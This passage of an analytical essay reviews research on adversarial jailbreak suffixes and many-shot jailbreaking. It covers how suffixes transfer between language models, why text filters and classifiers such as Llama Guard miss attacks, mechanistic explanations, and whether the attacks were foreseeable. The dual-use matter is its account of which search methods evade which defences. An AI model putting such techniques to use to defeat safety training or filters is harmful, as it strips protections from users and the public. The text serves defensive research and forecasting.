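Meade and colleagues also built suffixes directly on the resistant models, but these did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa, whereas adversarial images had usually transferred most easily between closely related models. Many of these failures are poor evidence about transfer, however, because the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were built on. Those built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate of harmful answers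 by only 4 percentage points on average.

To test whether a model can inherit robustness, the team trained an unaligned version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the copy gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test collections, compared with 0% for the original. But the copy had not learned to withstand attacks. GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, while the original resisted the attack for much longer.

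This complicates the distillation explanation for the transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5. A copy may have weaknesses that the original lacks, and an attack that exploits them won't work on the original.

Suffixes transferred better across requests. When a suffix worked on an imitation-trained model for the 25 requests used in the search, it usually worked on new ones too, including requests for hate speech, which the search had not covered.

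### Why the results differ

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, and they did not think their results contradicted the earlier ones. The choice of target models explains much of the difference, since Zou and colleagues had not tested transfer to open models safety-trained on preference data. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title. Its abstract describes the belief being tested as that suffixes are "highly transferable", rather than "universally transferable" as in the 2024 abstract.

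The judging rules also differed. Zou and colleagues used a simple check for particular phrases, which can mistake a harmless answer for a success. The 2024 study used Llama Guard, which may miss harmful answers. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard to filter a model's answers and GPT-4o to judge what got through. Across five attacks on three models, the filter reduced the average success rate only from 53% to 25%, so it missed nearly half of the answers that GPT-4o considered harmful. If Llama Guard was as lenient in the 2024 study, the true transfer rates were higher than reported, although this can't easily explain averages of exactly zero.

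Another difference is that Meade and colleagues always kept the suffix with the lowest loss, although Zou and colleagues had found that attacks on closed models succeeded less often late in one search. This choice may have favoured suffixes that fitted the models used in the search too closely to transfer well.

The number of attempts probably matters most. Averages over three searches show what an attacker can expect from one search, but an attacker can run hundreds and keep the best suffix. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, generated 1,000 suffixes with GCG, and the best one made Llama-2-7B comply with 76.7% of AdvBench requests. This figure measures success across requests, not transfer between models, but it shows how misleading an average can be, since a model that resists almost every suffix may still be easy to jailbreak for someone who keeps searching.

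### Transfer between model families

Du and colleagues mainly proposed a defence, but they also measured how well suffixes transfer between models from different developers. They built the suffixes on three open models that lacked this defence, using an attack designed to transfer well. GPT-4o scored the answers, and a score above 5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rate on each target.

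| Target | Built on Qwen-2.5-7B | Built on Llama-3-8B | Built on Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2-14B | 3% | 16% | 2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

Every combination produced some successes, including on Llama-2 and Gemma, where Meade and colleagues had found none, but most success rates were low. Yi-1.5 looks like an exception, though the table has no figures for requests without a suffix, so the model may have answered some of them anyway.

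The rate from Vicuna-13B to GPT-3.5 Turbo is only 2%. In July 2023, the better suffix built on Vicuna alone worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5. If Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers were still helping the attack, GPT-3.5 should stand out in the last column, but it doesn't. This is only weak evidence against the distillation explanation for 2023, because OpenAI may have changed the model or its filters in the meantime, and the two tests used different judges.

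Suffixes built on Llama-3-8B had the highest average success rates, at 20.75% on the open targets and 15% on the closed ones. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B was also the hardest of the three source models to attack with this method. A suffix that can overcome a resistant model may be more likely to overcome others. Sarah Ball, Niki Hasrati and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Suffixes built on the more resistant Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen-2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen-2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. However, Qwen-2.5 was also the easier target, which could explain the difference by itself.

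Suffixes usually transfer at rates closer to those Liu and colleagues found for images meant to produce one chosen label than to the much higher rates for images meant to produce any wrong label. A forecaster who relied on the most famous image results would therefore have overestimated how often a typical suffix transfers.

### Images that jailbreak one chatbot and no other

Adversarial images also transferred poorly when used to jailbreak chatbots. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models that take in images and text and reply in text. For each attack, they adjusted one image until the model gave harmful answers to many requests. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and how helpful the answers were.

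An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model, usually after fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the model had safety training. It had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image-processing component or language model.

Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one. The image worked on all eight but on no others, although attacking several networks together had been the most effective way to improve transfer between image classifiers.

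Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions that would make transfer easier. They took four models that started from identical components and differed only in how much extra training data they received. An image built on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. In another test, they built an image on a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on later versions. After three passes, the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the model's 30% without an attack. An image built on eight near-copies of a target worked on that target almost every time, but an outsider would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial chatbot.

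The team stressed that it had not shown transferable image jailbreaks to be impossible, and another team's work later justified that caution. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported image jailbreaks that do transfer, and attributed earlier failures to images that fitted their source model too closely. The text searches of June 2023 had likewise used good methods and failed, even though the attack was possible.

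### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Text suffixes transfer at least sometimes, whereas image jailbreaks almost never did. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, arguing that an attack can transfer if it changes the input that all models share, but usually can't if it changes a model's internal representation of that input.

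They proved this for a simple case. A network turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$, its representation, and its output is a weighted sum of them, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network computes the same output from every input but stores its internal numbers differently, as described by an invertible matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

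Because the two networks agree on every input, an altered input affects both equally. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the first network's output shifts by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. Suppose the first network outputs its first internal number, and the second network stores the same quantity as its second internal number. An attacker who raises the first internal number in both networks changes only the first network's output.

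If $Q$ is a random rotation of $H$ internal numbers, and the attacker has chosen the best $\delta$ for the first network, the typical size of the second network's shift, as a fraction of the first's, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, this is about 1.2%, and the shift is equally likely to be in the right or wrong direction.

The experiments fit this reasoning. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. Attacks that altered the pixels transferred well between them, but attacks that altered their inner layers mostly didn't. They then attacked language models with embeddings that matched no real token. These attacks could jailbreak the model they were built on but had almost no effect on other models with embeddings of the same length. A suffix made of real tokens avoids this problem because every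 chatbot can take the same text as input.

They also returned to a family of models on which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer, and attacked 16 of them with text suffixes. They built each suffix on two models and tested it on the other 14, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Success ranged from 0% to 100% for a single suffix, and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the two used to build it. The models received no images, so the test in effect measured transfer between their language models, some of which were identical or closely related.

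The proof does not fully explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues treat a picture as a change to the language model's internal numbers, because another component first converts the picture into embeddings. But all these chatbots also take the same pixels as input. If two chatbots responded to every picture in the same way, an altered picture would affect both, even if they represented it with different internal numbers. The failures therefore suggest that the chatbots respond differently to unusual pictures, which the proof does not explain.

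Still, like the main explanations of why adversarial images transfer, the hypothesis attributes transfer to similarities in what models learn. Tramèr and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues had traced it to what models learn from similar data, and Gupta and colleagues expect it when models have learned similar responses to the same inputs.

### Pushing a model away from refusal

None of this explains how a meaningless string makes a model comply. Ball and colleagues, who include Zico Kolter, looked for measurable features of suffixes that predict success. They relied on earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who had found a "refusal direction" in language models. To calculate it, researchers record a model's internal numbers $a$ for $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless requests and subtract one average from the other:

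$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{\text{harmful}}_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a^{\text{harmless}}_j$$

Adding $v$ to the internal numbers makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. The "push" of a suffix is the amount by which it reduces a request's alignment with this direction:

$$\text{push} = \langle a^{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a^{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle$$

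If a request scores 10 on its own and 4 with the suffix, the push is 6.

The team used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models. It then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time.

A larger push was associated with a higher chance of success on all four models. With the other measured features at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation. A suffix made for one request was therefore only slightly more likely to work on a related request than on an unrelated one.

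There is also some evidence that the push causes success. When the team changed the search to favour a larger push, the average success rate on Llama 3.2 rose slightly, from 1.4% to 2.1%. Both rates are low because most suffixes made for one request fail on others.

These results support the part of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation that covers why one alteration can work on many inputs, because shifting a model away from refusal can help an attack succeed with almost any harmful request.

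The evidence on transfer between models is thinner. Ball and colleagues studied it only between Llama 3.2 and Qwen-2.5. The push away from refusal predicted which of Llama's suffixes would work on Qwen, but too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama to show any pattern. The study also doesn't explain why the same string would push two different models away from refusal.

### Drowning out the request

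*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examined how a suffix affects a language model's calculations. The model uses a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens into its calculation for the current one. The tokens that matter most to the suffix's effect are the ones the chat application inserts between the user's message and the reply.

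When the team blocked attention from the suffix to those inserted tokens, almost every successful jailbreak failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally had this effect. Blocking attention to the inserted tokens usually stopped the attack even when the team had already written an agreeing opening for the model. The suffix must therefore do more than produce the agreeing phrase that the search aims for.

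The team then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last inserted token, with the contributions adding up to 1. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreaks, and in some layers they accounted for nearly all of the output. The harmful request contributed very little at this point, where the reply begins, which may explain why the model doesn't refuse it.

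This would also explain why some suffixes work on many requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of them, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%. In a sample of 350 suffixes, those that dominated attention more strongly in one layer tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical, so dominance accounts for some of the variation but much of it has other causes.

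The dominant labels that universal image alterations produced are a partial precedent for suffixes that dominate a model's attention. But this study, too, concerns success across requests on one model. The team found a similar pattern on Qwen2.5 but did not test whether a suffix that dominates attention in one model also does so in another.

### Do suffixes carry meaning?

Zhao and colleagues apply Ilyas and colleagues' idea of non-robust features to suffixes. They report that a suffix that gives a model's answers a particular harmless style can also weaken its refusals, and that some jailbreak suffixes change ordinary answers in a recognisable way. With one such suffix, Llama-2 wrote its health tips as a computer program.

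The effect depends on the style. One suffix made Llama-2-7B answer 88% of harmless requests in verse but produced no harmful answers. A suffix for another style worked about as well on harmless requests and led to harmful answers 68% of the time. A suffix can therefore carry a strong feature without being a jailbreak, and the paper doesn't fully explain why only some of these suffixes lead to harmful answers.

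The study supports the claim that suffixes can carry information that a model uses, even when they look like gibberish to people. It provides less support for the claim that different models share a weakness because they learned the same features from similar data. Zhao and colleagues do not report an experiment like the one in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on altered images.

### Filters and classifiers

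Most image defences had failed once researchers designed attacks against them. Du and colleagues compared jailbreak defences using GCG and four other automatic attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 harmful requests in each of the 15 tests. The table gives the attack success rates and added delay for some of the defences. The AutoDAN attack is designed to produce less conspicuous text than GCG does.

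| Defence | GCG on Vicuna | AutoDAN on Qwen | Average of 15 tests | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 61% | 53% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 9% | 61% | 36% | 0.09 s |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 60% | 23% | 38.83 s |
| Llama Guard, before the answer | 25% | 38% | 26% | 0.38 s |
| Llama Guard, after the answer | 28% | 32% | 25% | 0.41 s |
| WildGuard, before the answer | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2.30 s |
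| WildGuard, after the answer | 3% | 1% | 1% | 2.23 s |
| TrapSuffix | 5% | 0% | 1% | almost none |

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It catches gibberish suffixes easily, and it stopped most of GCG's attacks on Vicuna but none of AutoDAN's on any of the three models. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's answers to the altered versions. These changes break a GCG suffix, which depends on its exact tokens, but they hardly affected AutoDAN's attacks on Qwen.

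This outcome resembles the earlier failure of detectors for altered images. The text filters rely on suffixes being strange or fragile, but these traits are a side effect of one search method, and attackers can choose a method that doesn't produce them.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that check the request, the answer or both for harmful content, so it matters less whether the text looks strange. Llama Guard let through about half of the successful attacks, while WildGuard stopped nearly all of them. GuardReasoner, which generates reasoning before classifying the text, did as well as WildGuard but added more than ten seconds of delay.

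These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the best classifiers would stop a determined attacker. The attacks targeted only the chatbot, and Du and colleagues report attacks adapted to a defence only against their own. A classifier is also a neural network, so the history of adversarial images gives reason to expect that it has adversarial examples too, although an attacker would have to find text that fools both models. The comparison also doesn't show how often each classifier blocked harmless requests, and a classifier can achieve a very low attack success rate by blocking too much.

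### Training a model to resist the search

Standard image classifiers had almost no resistance to deliberate attacks, which would have suggested that ordinary safety training would help little. The preference-trained models in the study by Meade and colleagues were more resistant than that. They still failed against the best of a large number of suffixes, but attacking them took more effort and the results were less predictable.

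To make the search for a suffix fail, Du and colleagues chose 100 strings that are rare in normal text and trained the model so that the search tends to drift towards them. Most suffixes containing these "traps" don't work, and the company running the model can recognise the traps in those that do.

The defence stopped fewer attacks than the headline result suggests. The abstract gives an average success rate "below 0.01%", but the results table gives it as a fraction, 0.01, which is 1%. Even this figure leaves out successful jailbreaks that contained a trap. In total, 124 of the 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, produced harmful answers. The team could trace 109 of these attacks, but the attacker had already received the answer. The training also lowered some test scores. Qwen's accuracy on one reasoning test fell from 82.6% to 78.4%, and Vicuna's on a general knowledge test fell from 54.6% to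 50.4%, though Llama's scores changed less or improved.

The method resembles gradient masking because it gives the search a misleading signal. Du and colleagues tested the usual workaround, a transfer attack from an undefended copy, but suffixes built on the original models never worked on the defended versions. This is stronger evidence than many image defences had at first.

They also tested an attacker who knew all the traps and avoided them. Using GCG on Qwen, this attacker failed on all 25 requests, even with up to 4,000 steps. But 25 failures do not rule out a moderate success rate. An attack that succeeds 11% of the time would still fail on all 25 requests with probability $(1-0.11)^{25}$, or about 5%. GCG was also one of the weaker attacks on undefended Qwen, succeeding 28% of the time, compared with 94% for the strongest. They did not test the strongest attack with knowledge of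 the traps.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defence that requires no training. Suffixes work by dominating attention, so the team found the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the tokens before the reply, and reduced these to a tenth of their strength. On a set of GCG prompts that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the team made the suffixes before applying the defence, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

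Outsiders can measure whether an attack works on the companies' own chatbots, but they usually can't tell which defence stopped a failed one. Better training, a separate classifier or a poor match with the small source model could each explain the very low success rate in the 2026 tests on GPT-5 and Claude agents. Meade and colleagues largely left commercial models out of their analysis because a company can block known suffixes without announcing it and doesn't normally disclose which filters surround its model.

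## How far each jailbreak could have been foreseen

Someone who knew the research on adversarial images but had never seen a jailbreak suffix could have reasoned as follows:

1. Neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard training method, have adversarial examples.
2. Aligned language models learn by gradient descent.
3. Networks that learn from similar data share weaknesses.
4. Therefore some text will make an aligned model comply with a harmful request, a program can find that text, and some of it will also work on other companies' models.

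This argument doesn't rely on hindsight, because Carlini and colleagues wrote in June 2023 that for any trained network and any chosen behaviour, it is "almost always possible" to build an input that causes the behaviour. They thought alignment training was unlikely to remove the danger because it didn't specifically account for optimised inputs.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, though. They don't establish how hard the text is to find or that it would be universal. A forecaster would have had to infer universality from the universal image alterations of 2016 and the text triggers of 2019.

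### Would working strings exist?

An aligned model differs somewhat from an ordinary network because its developer has usually trained it on some attacks already. OpenAI, for example, collected extra training data after a tester got dangerous instructions out of an early version of GPT-4. This resembles adversarial training, which partly protected image models when most other defences failed, so aligned models might have partly resisted attacks too.

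The image research also suggests why chatbots weren't protected against these suffixes. Zou and colleagues point out that the best image defences usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. They say this is one reason almost nobody uses those defences in practice, along with the computing they require and the loss of accuracy. Developers had trained their chatbots mainly against prompts that people write, and had little reason to expect the protection to extend to strings no person would write.

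Text gave a more specific reason for doubt. In the linear explanation of adversarial images, an attacker adds up tiny changes to thousands of pixels, but a 20-token suffix offers only 20 choices. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that discrete tokens leave the attacker far fewer effective dimensions to work with. Each choice is a large change, however, and the choices combine in an enormous number of ways. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. Suppose that only one in $10^{80}$ works. The number of working suffixes is still

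$$10^{90} \times 10^{-80} = 10^{10}$$

or ten billion. But someone trying suffixes at random would need about $10^{80}$ attempts to find one. It is therefore possible to be almost sure that working strings exist and still doubt that anyone will ever find them.

By mid-2023, handwritten jailbreaks had already shown that some prompts could bypass a model's safety training. Zou and colleagues also found it fairly easy to attack models through embeddings that match no real token. Adversarial images gave good reason to expect that jailbreaks would exist, but this added little to what users already knew.

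### Could a program find them?

In June 2023, the most direct evidence on this question was misleading. The leading searches for adversarial prompts had mostly failed on Vicuna, but Carlini and colleagues argued that these searches were too weak to show that alignment training worked.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), a chapter in a history of environmental and health hazards, describes a worse version of the same mistake. British officials identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, but research into whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. In the meantime, the government kept citing the absence of evidence when nobody was looking for any. The agency calls this treating "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, had looked for evidence and measured how poor their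 tools were.

Their reply is only partly convincing, because the weakness of one search doesn't imply that a stronger one is possible. Every encrypted message has a key, but nobody expects to find it by searching. A forecaster needed a reason to think suffixes were easier to find than encryption keys.

Published work did give a reason to expect a reliable search for jailbreak suffixes. The gradient gives rough but useful guidance about which tokens to swap, whereas a wrong guess at a secret key gives no hint about which guess to try next. Searches were also improving, as ARCA had shown in March 2023. A careful reader in June 2023 could reasonably have thought it more likely than not that someone would find a reliable search within a few years, but would have had little basis for expecting one in July.

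The doubts about searching through text also turned out to be partly right. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the search for attacks on language models is extremely inefficient and not much better than random. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the June 2023 paper. Automatic attacks on image classifiers did better than people and consistently found the worst inputs, but according to the 2025 paper, people were still better than programs at attacking language models. The image record was therefore a good guide to whether a program could find working strings, but not to whether programs would become the best attackers.

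### Would they work on other models?

Both theory and experiments supported the premise that similar training produces shared weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues studied an alteration that shifts a picture in the direction from the average of one class to the average of another. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, this fools any accurate linear classifier and some more complex ones. The alteration depends only on the data, so an attacker can compute it without knowing anything about the model.

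The researchers also drew random alterations from the region of adversarial examples around each image. These fooled the network used to map the region 99% of the time and a second network 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the figures were 80% and 63%. But the researchers also built a case in which two accurate, fragile models shared no weaknesses, so the premise describes only a tendency.

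All these attacks succeeded if the network gave any wrong label. Images built to make one network give a chosen label had rarely made another network give that label. If a jailbreak is like an attack that aims for a chosen label, a forecaster should have expected very little transfer.

Two replies to this objection were possible at the time. A jailbreak may be less like a chosen label than it seems, because an attacker who only needs the model to comply can accept many different answers. Also, building an image on several networks at once had made chosen labels transfer more often. These replies justified expecting some transfer, but later tests of suffixes found low transfer rates, which mostly supported the objection.

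Attacks on speech recognition had often transferred poorly, and this counterexample is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation is that an attack on a speech recogniser usually has to produce one exact transcript, while a jailbreak doesn't. Researchers had also found universal perturbations for audio, so speech systems had at least one of the properties the argument needs. Still, nobody in 2022 had a strong reason to think images were a better precedent for chatbots than speech was. It would be hindsight bias to rely on images alone because that precedent turned out to be right.

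Zou and colleagues called the transfer surprising, but they also suggested that, since the attacks work at all on models as different as Bard and Claude, such behaviour may be "expected across language models trained on any similar sources". They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it is weak evidence that they could have predicted it. Their surprise is somewhat better evidence that transfer was hard to foresee, because they knew the image research well. But they may have been surprised by how well the suffixes transferred rather than by the fact that any did.

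### The same test for many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking requires a different argument, which depends on whether examples of compliance can weaken a model's refusals and whether the effect keeps growing as the attacker adds more examples.

The argument for the first claim starts from in-context learning, since a model can pick up the pattern of an assistant that answers every question just as it picks up other patterns. In October 2023, Wei, Wang and colleagues published their In-Context Attack, which greatly weakened the obvious objection that a list of harmful answers might make a model refuse more firmly.

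The second claim was less certain. The benefit could have levelled off after twenty examples, or the model could have handled very long prompts poorly. Wolf and colleagues' theorem supported the idea that longer prompts would work better, but their estimates did not suggest that an attacker would need hundreds of examples.

Research on adversarial images has no bearing on either claim. Rando and colleagues compare attacks on language models with attacks on classifiers at length, but they mention long inputs only briefly, as one of several ways to weaken a model's safeguards. They give long inputs as one reason nobody can set a meaningful limit on what an attacker may try. Image researchers did set a limit, usually allowing only small changes to a picture, which excluded attacks of this kind from their experiments.

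### Saying it, implying it and preparing for it

For each claim, the table treats separately whether someone had predicted it and whether it followed from published work, because a published prediction can go unused and a result can follow from papers that nobody has put together. The suffix entries cover what was known just before July 2023, and the many-shot entries cover what was known just before April 2024.

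| Claim | Had anyone said it publicly? | Did it follow from published results? | Had developers shown that they were preparing for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes: some text makes an aligned model comply | Yes, including OpenAI | Yes | Yes, OpenAI planned to monitor abuse and update its models |
| Suffixes: a program can find it | Yes, as a conjecture in June 2023 | Plausible, but the best searches were failing | No |
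| Suffixes: one string works for many requests | In 2019, for models that did not refuse requests | Probably, given a search that worked | No |
| Suffixes: the string works on closed chatbots | Only for language systems in general, in 2019 | Some transfer, but not how much | No |
| Many-shot: examples weaken refusals | Yes, in 2023 | Yes, by October 2023 | No |
| Many-shot: the effect grows up to hundreds of examples | Only as a general theorem about longer prompts | Likely, but it needed a test | Google was developing more tests for long inputs, without naming a danger |

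The last column covers only what companies published, so a "no" doesn't rule out private work. Even so, both attacks were fairly foreseeable if the test is whether anyone had predicted them, but the companies showed almost no sign of having prepared for them.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Andy Stirling, a technology policy researcher, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that scientific advisers are under pressure to treat every gap in knowledge as a measurable risk. He separates four conditions that need different treatment. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* distinguishes them by how much people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each. The European Environment Agency uses three of the four, and its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) gives an example of each, with its date.

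Risk means that people know the possible outcomes and can give them well-founded probabilities. The agency's example is lung disease and cancer caused by asbestos, from 1965 onwards.

Under uncertainty, people know what could happen but have no adequate basis for saying how likely it is. The agency classes antibiotics in animal feed as a case of uncertainty from 1969 onward, because scientists knew that the practice could lead to resistance in people but not how probable this was.

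Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about how to frame the options, outcomes or harms. Stirling's example is genetically modified crops, which he and his colleagues studied in 1999 by comparing leading science advisers' assessments. Their method shows how the ranking of the options depends on how each person frames the problem. Asking "Is this safe?" can lead to a different policy than asking "Is this worse than what we have now?", even if everyone accepts the same measurements.

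Ignorance means that some possibilities have not occurred to anyone. Before 1974, nobody had suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that seemed harmless in normal use, could damage the ozone layer, so no risk assessment could have included a probability for this.

According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, the philosopher Dominic Roser argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. He says we almost always have some subjective probability and should use it if it is the best available. By this reasoning, a forecaster in early 2023 could have put 30% on transfer and planned accordingly. This is a fair challenge to the category of uncertainty, but the category of ignorance remains, because a forecaster can't assign a probability to a specific attack that nobody has thought of. They could reserve some probability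 for "something else", but that would give little help in deciding what to test.

### Uncertainty or ignorance?

Neither jailbreak was a risk in this strict sense, because nobody could have estimated its probability beforehand. Published transfer rates between image classifiers varied too widely to base an estimate on, and nobody had transfer rates for suffixes on aligned chatbots.

The agency's CFC example suggests how to choose between the other categories. The agency dates the end of ignorance to 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which CFCs could damage the ozone layer. By that standard, ignorance about an attack ends when someone publishes a specific account of how it could work, even if nobody has shown that it works.

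The ideas needed to foresee the suffixes had been published by June 2023 at the latest, when Carlini and colleagues' conjecture about better searches followed Wallace and colleagues' 2019 plan for transferring triggers. The argument that nobody foresaw them is that nobody had combined these ideas to predict that one string would work on several companies' chatbots. Companies that planned for jailbreaks were thinking of people typing prompts, and the suffixes astonished some experts on image attacks.

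Still, uncertainty seems the better description. Joining the two ideas required no new concept, and anyone who joined them would have known what to look for but had no way to tell how likely the combination was to work.

How far many-shot jailbreaking could have been foreseen depends more on the date. When Anthropic raised Claude's context window to 100,000 tokens in May 2023, Wolf and colleagues had already published their theorem, but the In-Context Attack was still five months away. Nobody had publicly suggested that a long window would let an attacker use hundreds of examples. Ignorance is a reasonable description of the situation then, but it is much harder to defend for early 2024. By that time, readers could see that a few examples weakened refusals and that context windows had room for hundreds. The remaining uncertainty was whether more examples would weaken refusals further.

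Anthropic's later remark about "unforeseen consequences" doesn't count against this reading, because it may describe only what developers expected when they lengthened their context windows.

Ambiguity about what counts as harmful may explain the lack of preparation better than either. Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" output has no formal definition, and that even people struggle to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for a weapon would be useful. A company could see a jailbreak as a security breach or as an embarrassing way to get information that is already online. Zou and colleagues judged that publishing their attack would do little additional harm for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread. A developer who shared that view could have expected the attack and still decided not to put much effort into preventing it.

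Developers can also prepare for risks that nobody has identified yet. The European Environment Agency suggests looking for properties that make any surprise worse, such as a substance's novelty and persistence. CFCs would have raised concern on both counts before anyone knew they damaged the ozone layer. In AI, persistence is a more useful warning sign than novelty, because almost every release is new in some way. A company can shorten the context window on its own service within a day, but nobody can recall model weights once the public has copied them, and the suffix attack depended on such weights. In the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the agency gives scientific ignorance as one reason to make more use of long-term scenarios. A team that had asked in May 2023 what an attacker could do with 100,000 tokens might have thought of filling them with examples.

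### How finely to describe the event

All these verdicts depend on what counts as "the attack". Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster in early 2023 is 95% sure that working strings exist. If they do, the forecaster gives a 60% chance that a program will find some within two years. If that happens, there is a 70% chance that one string will work for many requests, and if that happens too, a 50% chance that such a string will work on closed chatbots. The probability of the whole event is

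$$0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \approx 0.20$$

The same forecaster gives a 57% chance that a program will find a working string at all. The forecaster's numbers could therefore be used to argue either that the attack was expected or that it was thought unlikely. Adding details, such as a success rate above 30% on GPT-3.5, would make any prediction look very unlikely, while removing enough of them leaves "someone will find a new jailbreak", which was close to certain.

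One way to limit this freedom is to use the least detailed description from which a developer would have known what to test. For the suffixes, it would be enough to predict that strings found on open models sometimes work on closed ones. A company that took this seriously could have run existing search methods on an open chatbot and tried the resulting strings on its own. By June 2023, published work gave reason to make this prediction, though not with high confidence.

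The prediction that "long inputs may create new dangers" is too vague to be useful for many-shot jailbreaking. A company acting on it could have tested whether a chatbot still refuses harmful requests after reading a novel, and the chatbot could have passed that test and still been vulnerable to the attack. Foreseeing the attack required predicting that the input would contain examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. There was good reason to make that prediction from October 2023, about six months before Anthropic announced the attack.

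### Whose knowledge counts

The European Environment Agency distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. "Societal ignorance" means that nobody has the relevant knowledge, and the remedy is research. "Institutional ignorance" means that the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the people making the decision, and the remedy is better communication.

Google in mid-2023 may have been an example of institutional ignorance, in which a company's employees collectively know much more than any one team uses. Some of its researchers had published the June conjecture, but there is no record of whether it reached the people responsible for Bard. OpenAI also employed people who knew the research on adversarial examples well.

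Anthropic directly addressed institutional ignorance by privately briefing the people at other companies who could act on many-shot jailbreaking before announcing it. Zou and colleagues did the same for the suffixes, but only a few days before publication.

The evidence that an attack was foreseeable is therefore stronger for the field than for a company, and weakest for a safety team. The field's knowledge is in dated papers that anyone can check, while a safety team's expectations are mostly in internal documents. A team may also have foreseen an attack but failed to persuade its company to delay a product. Stirling notes that in the early stages of the ozone and BSE cases, warnings came from dissenting voices and did not appear in formal assessments as possible risks. If anyone inside these companies gave a similar warning about suffixes or long inputs, it would probably not appear in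 a system card or product announcement.
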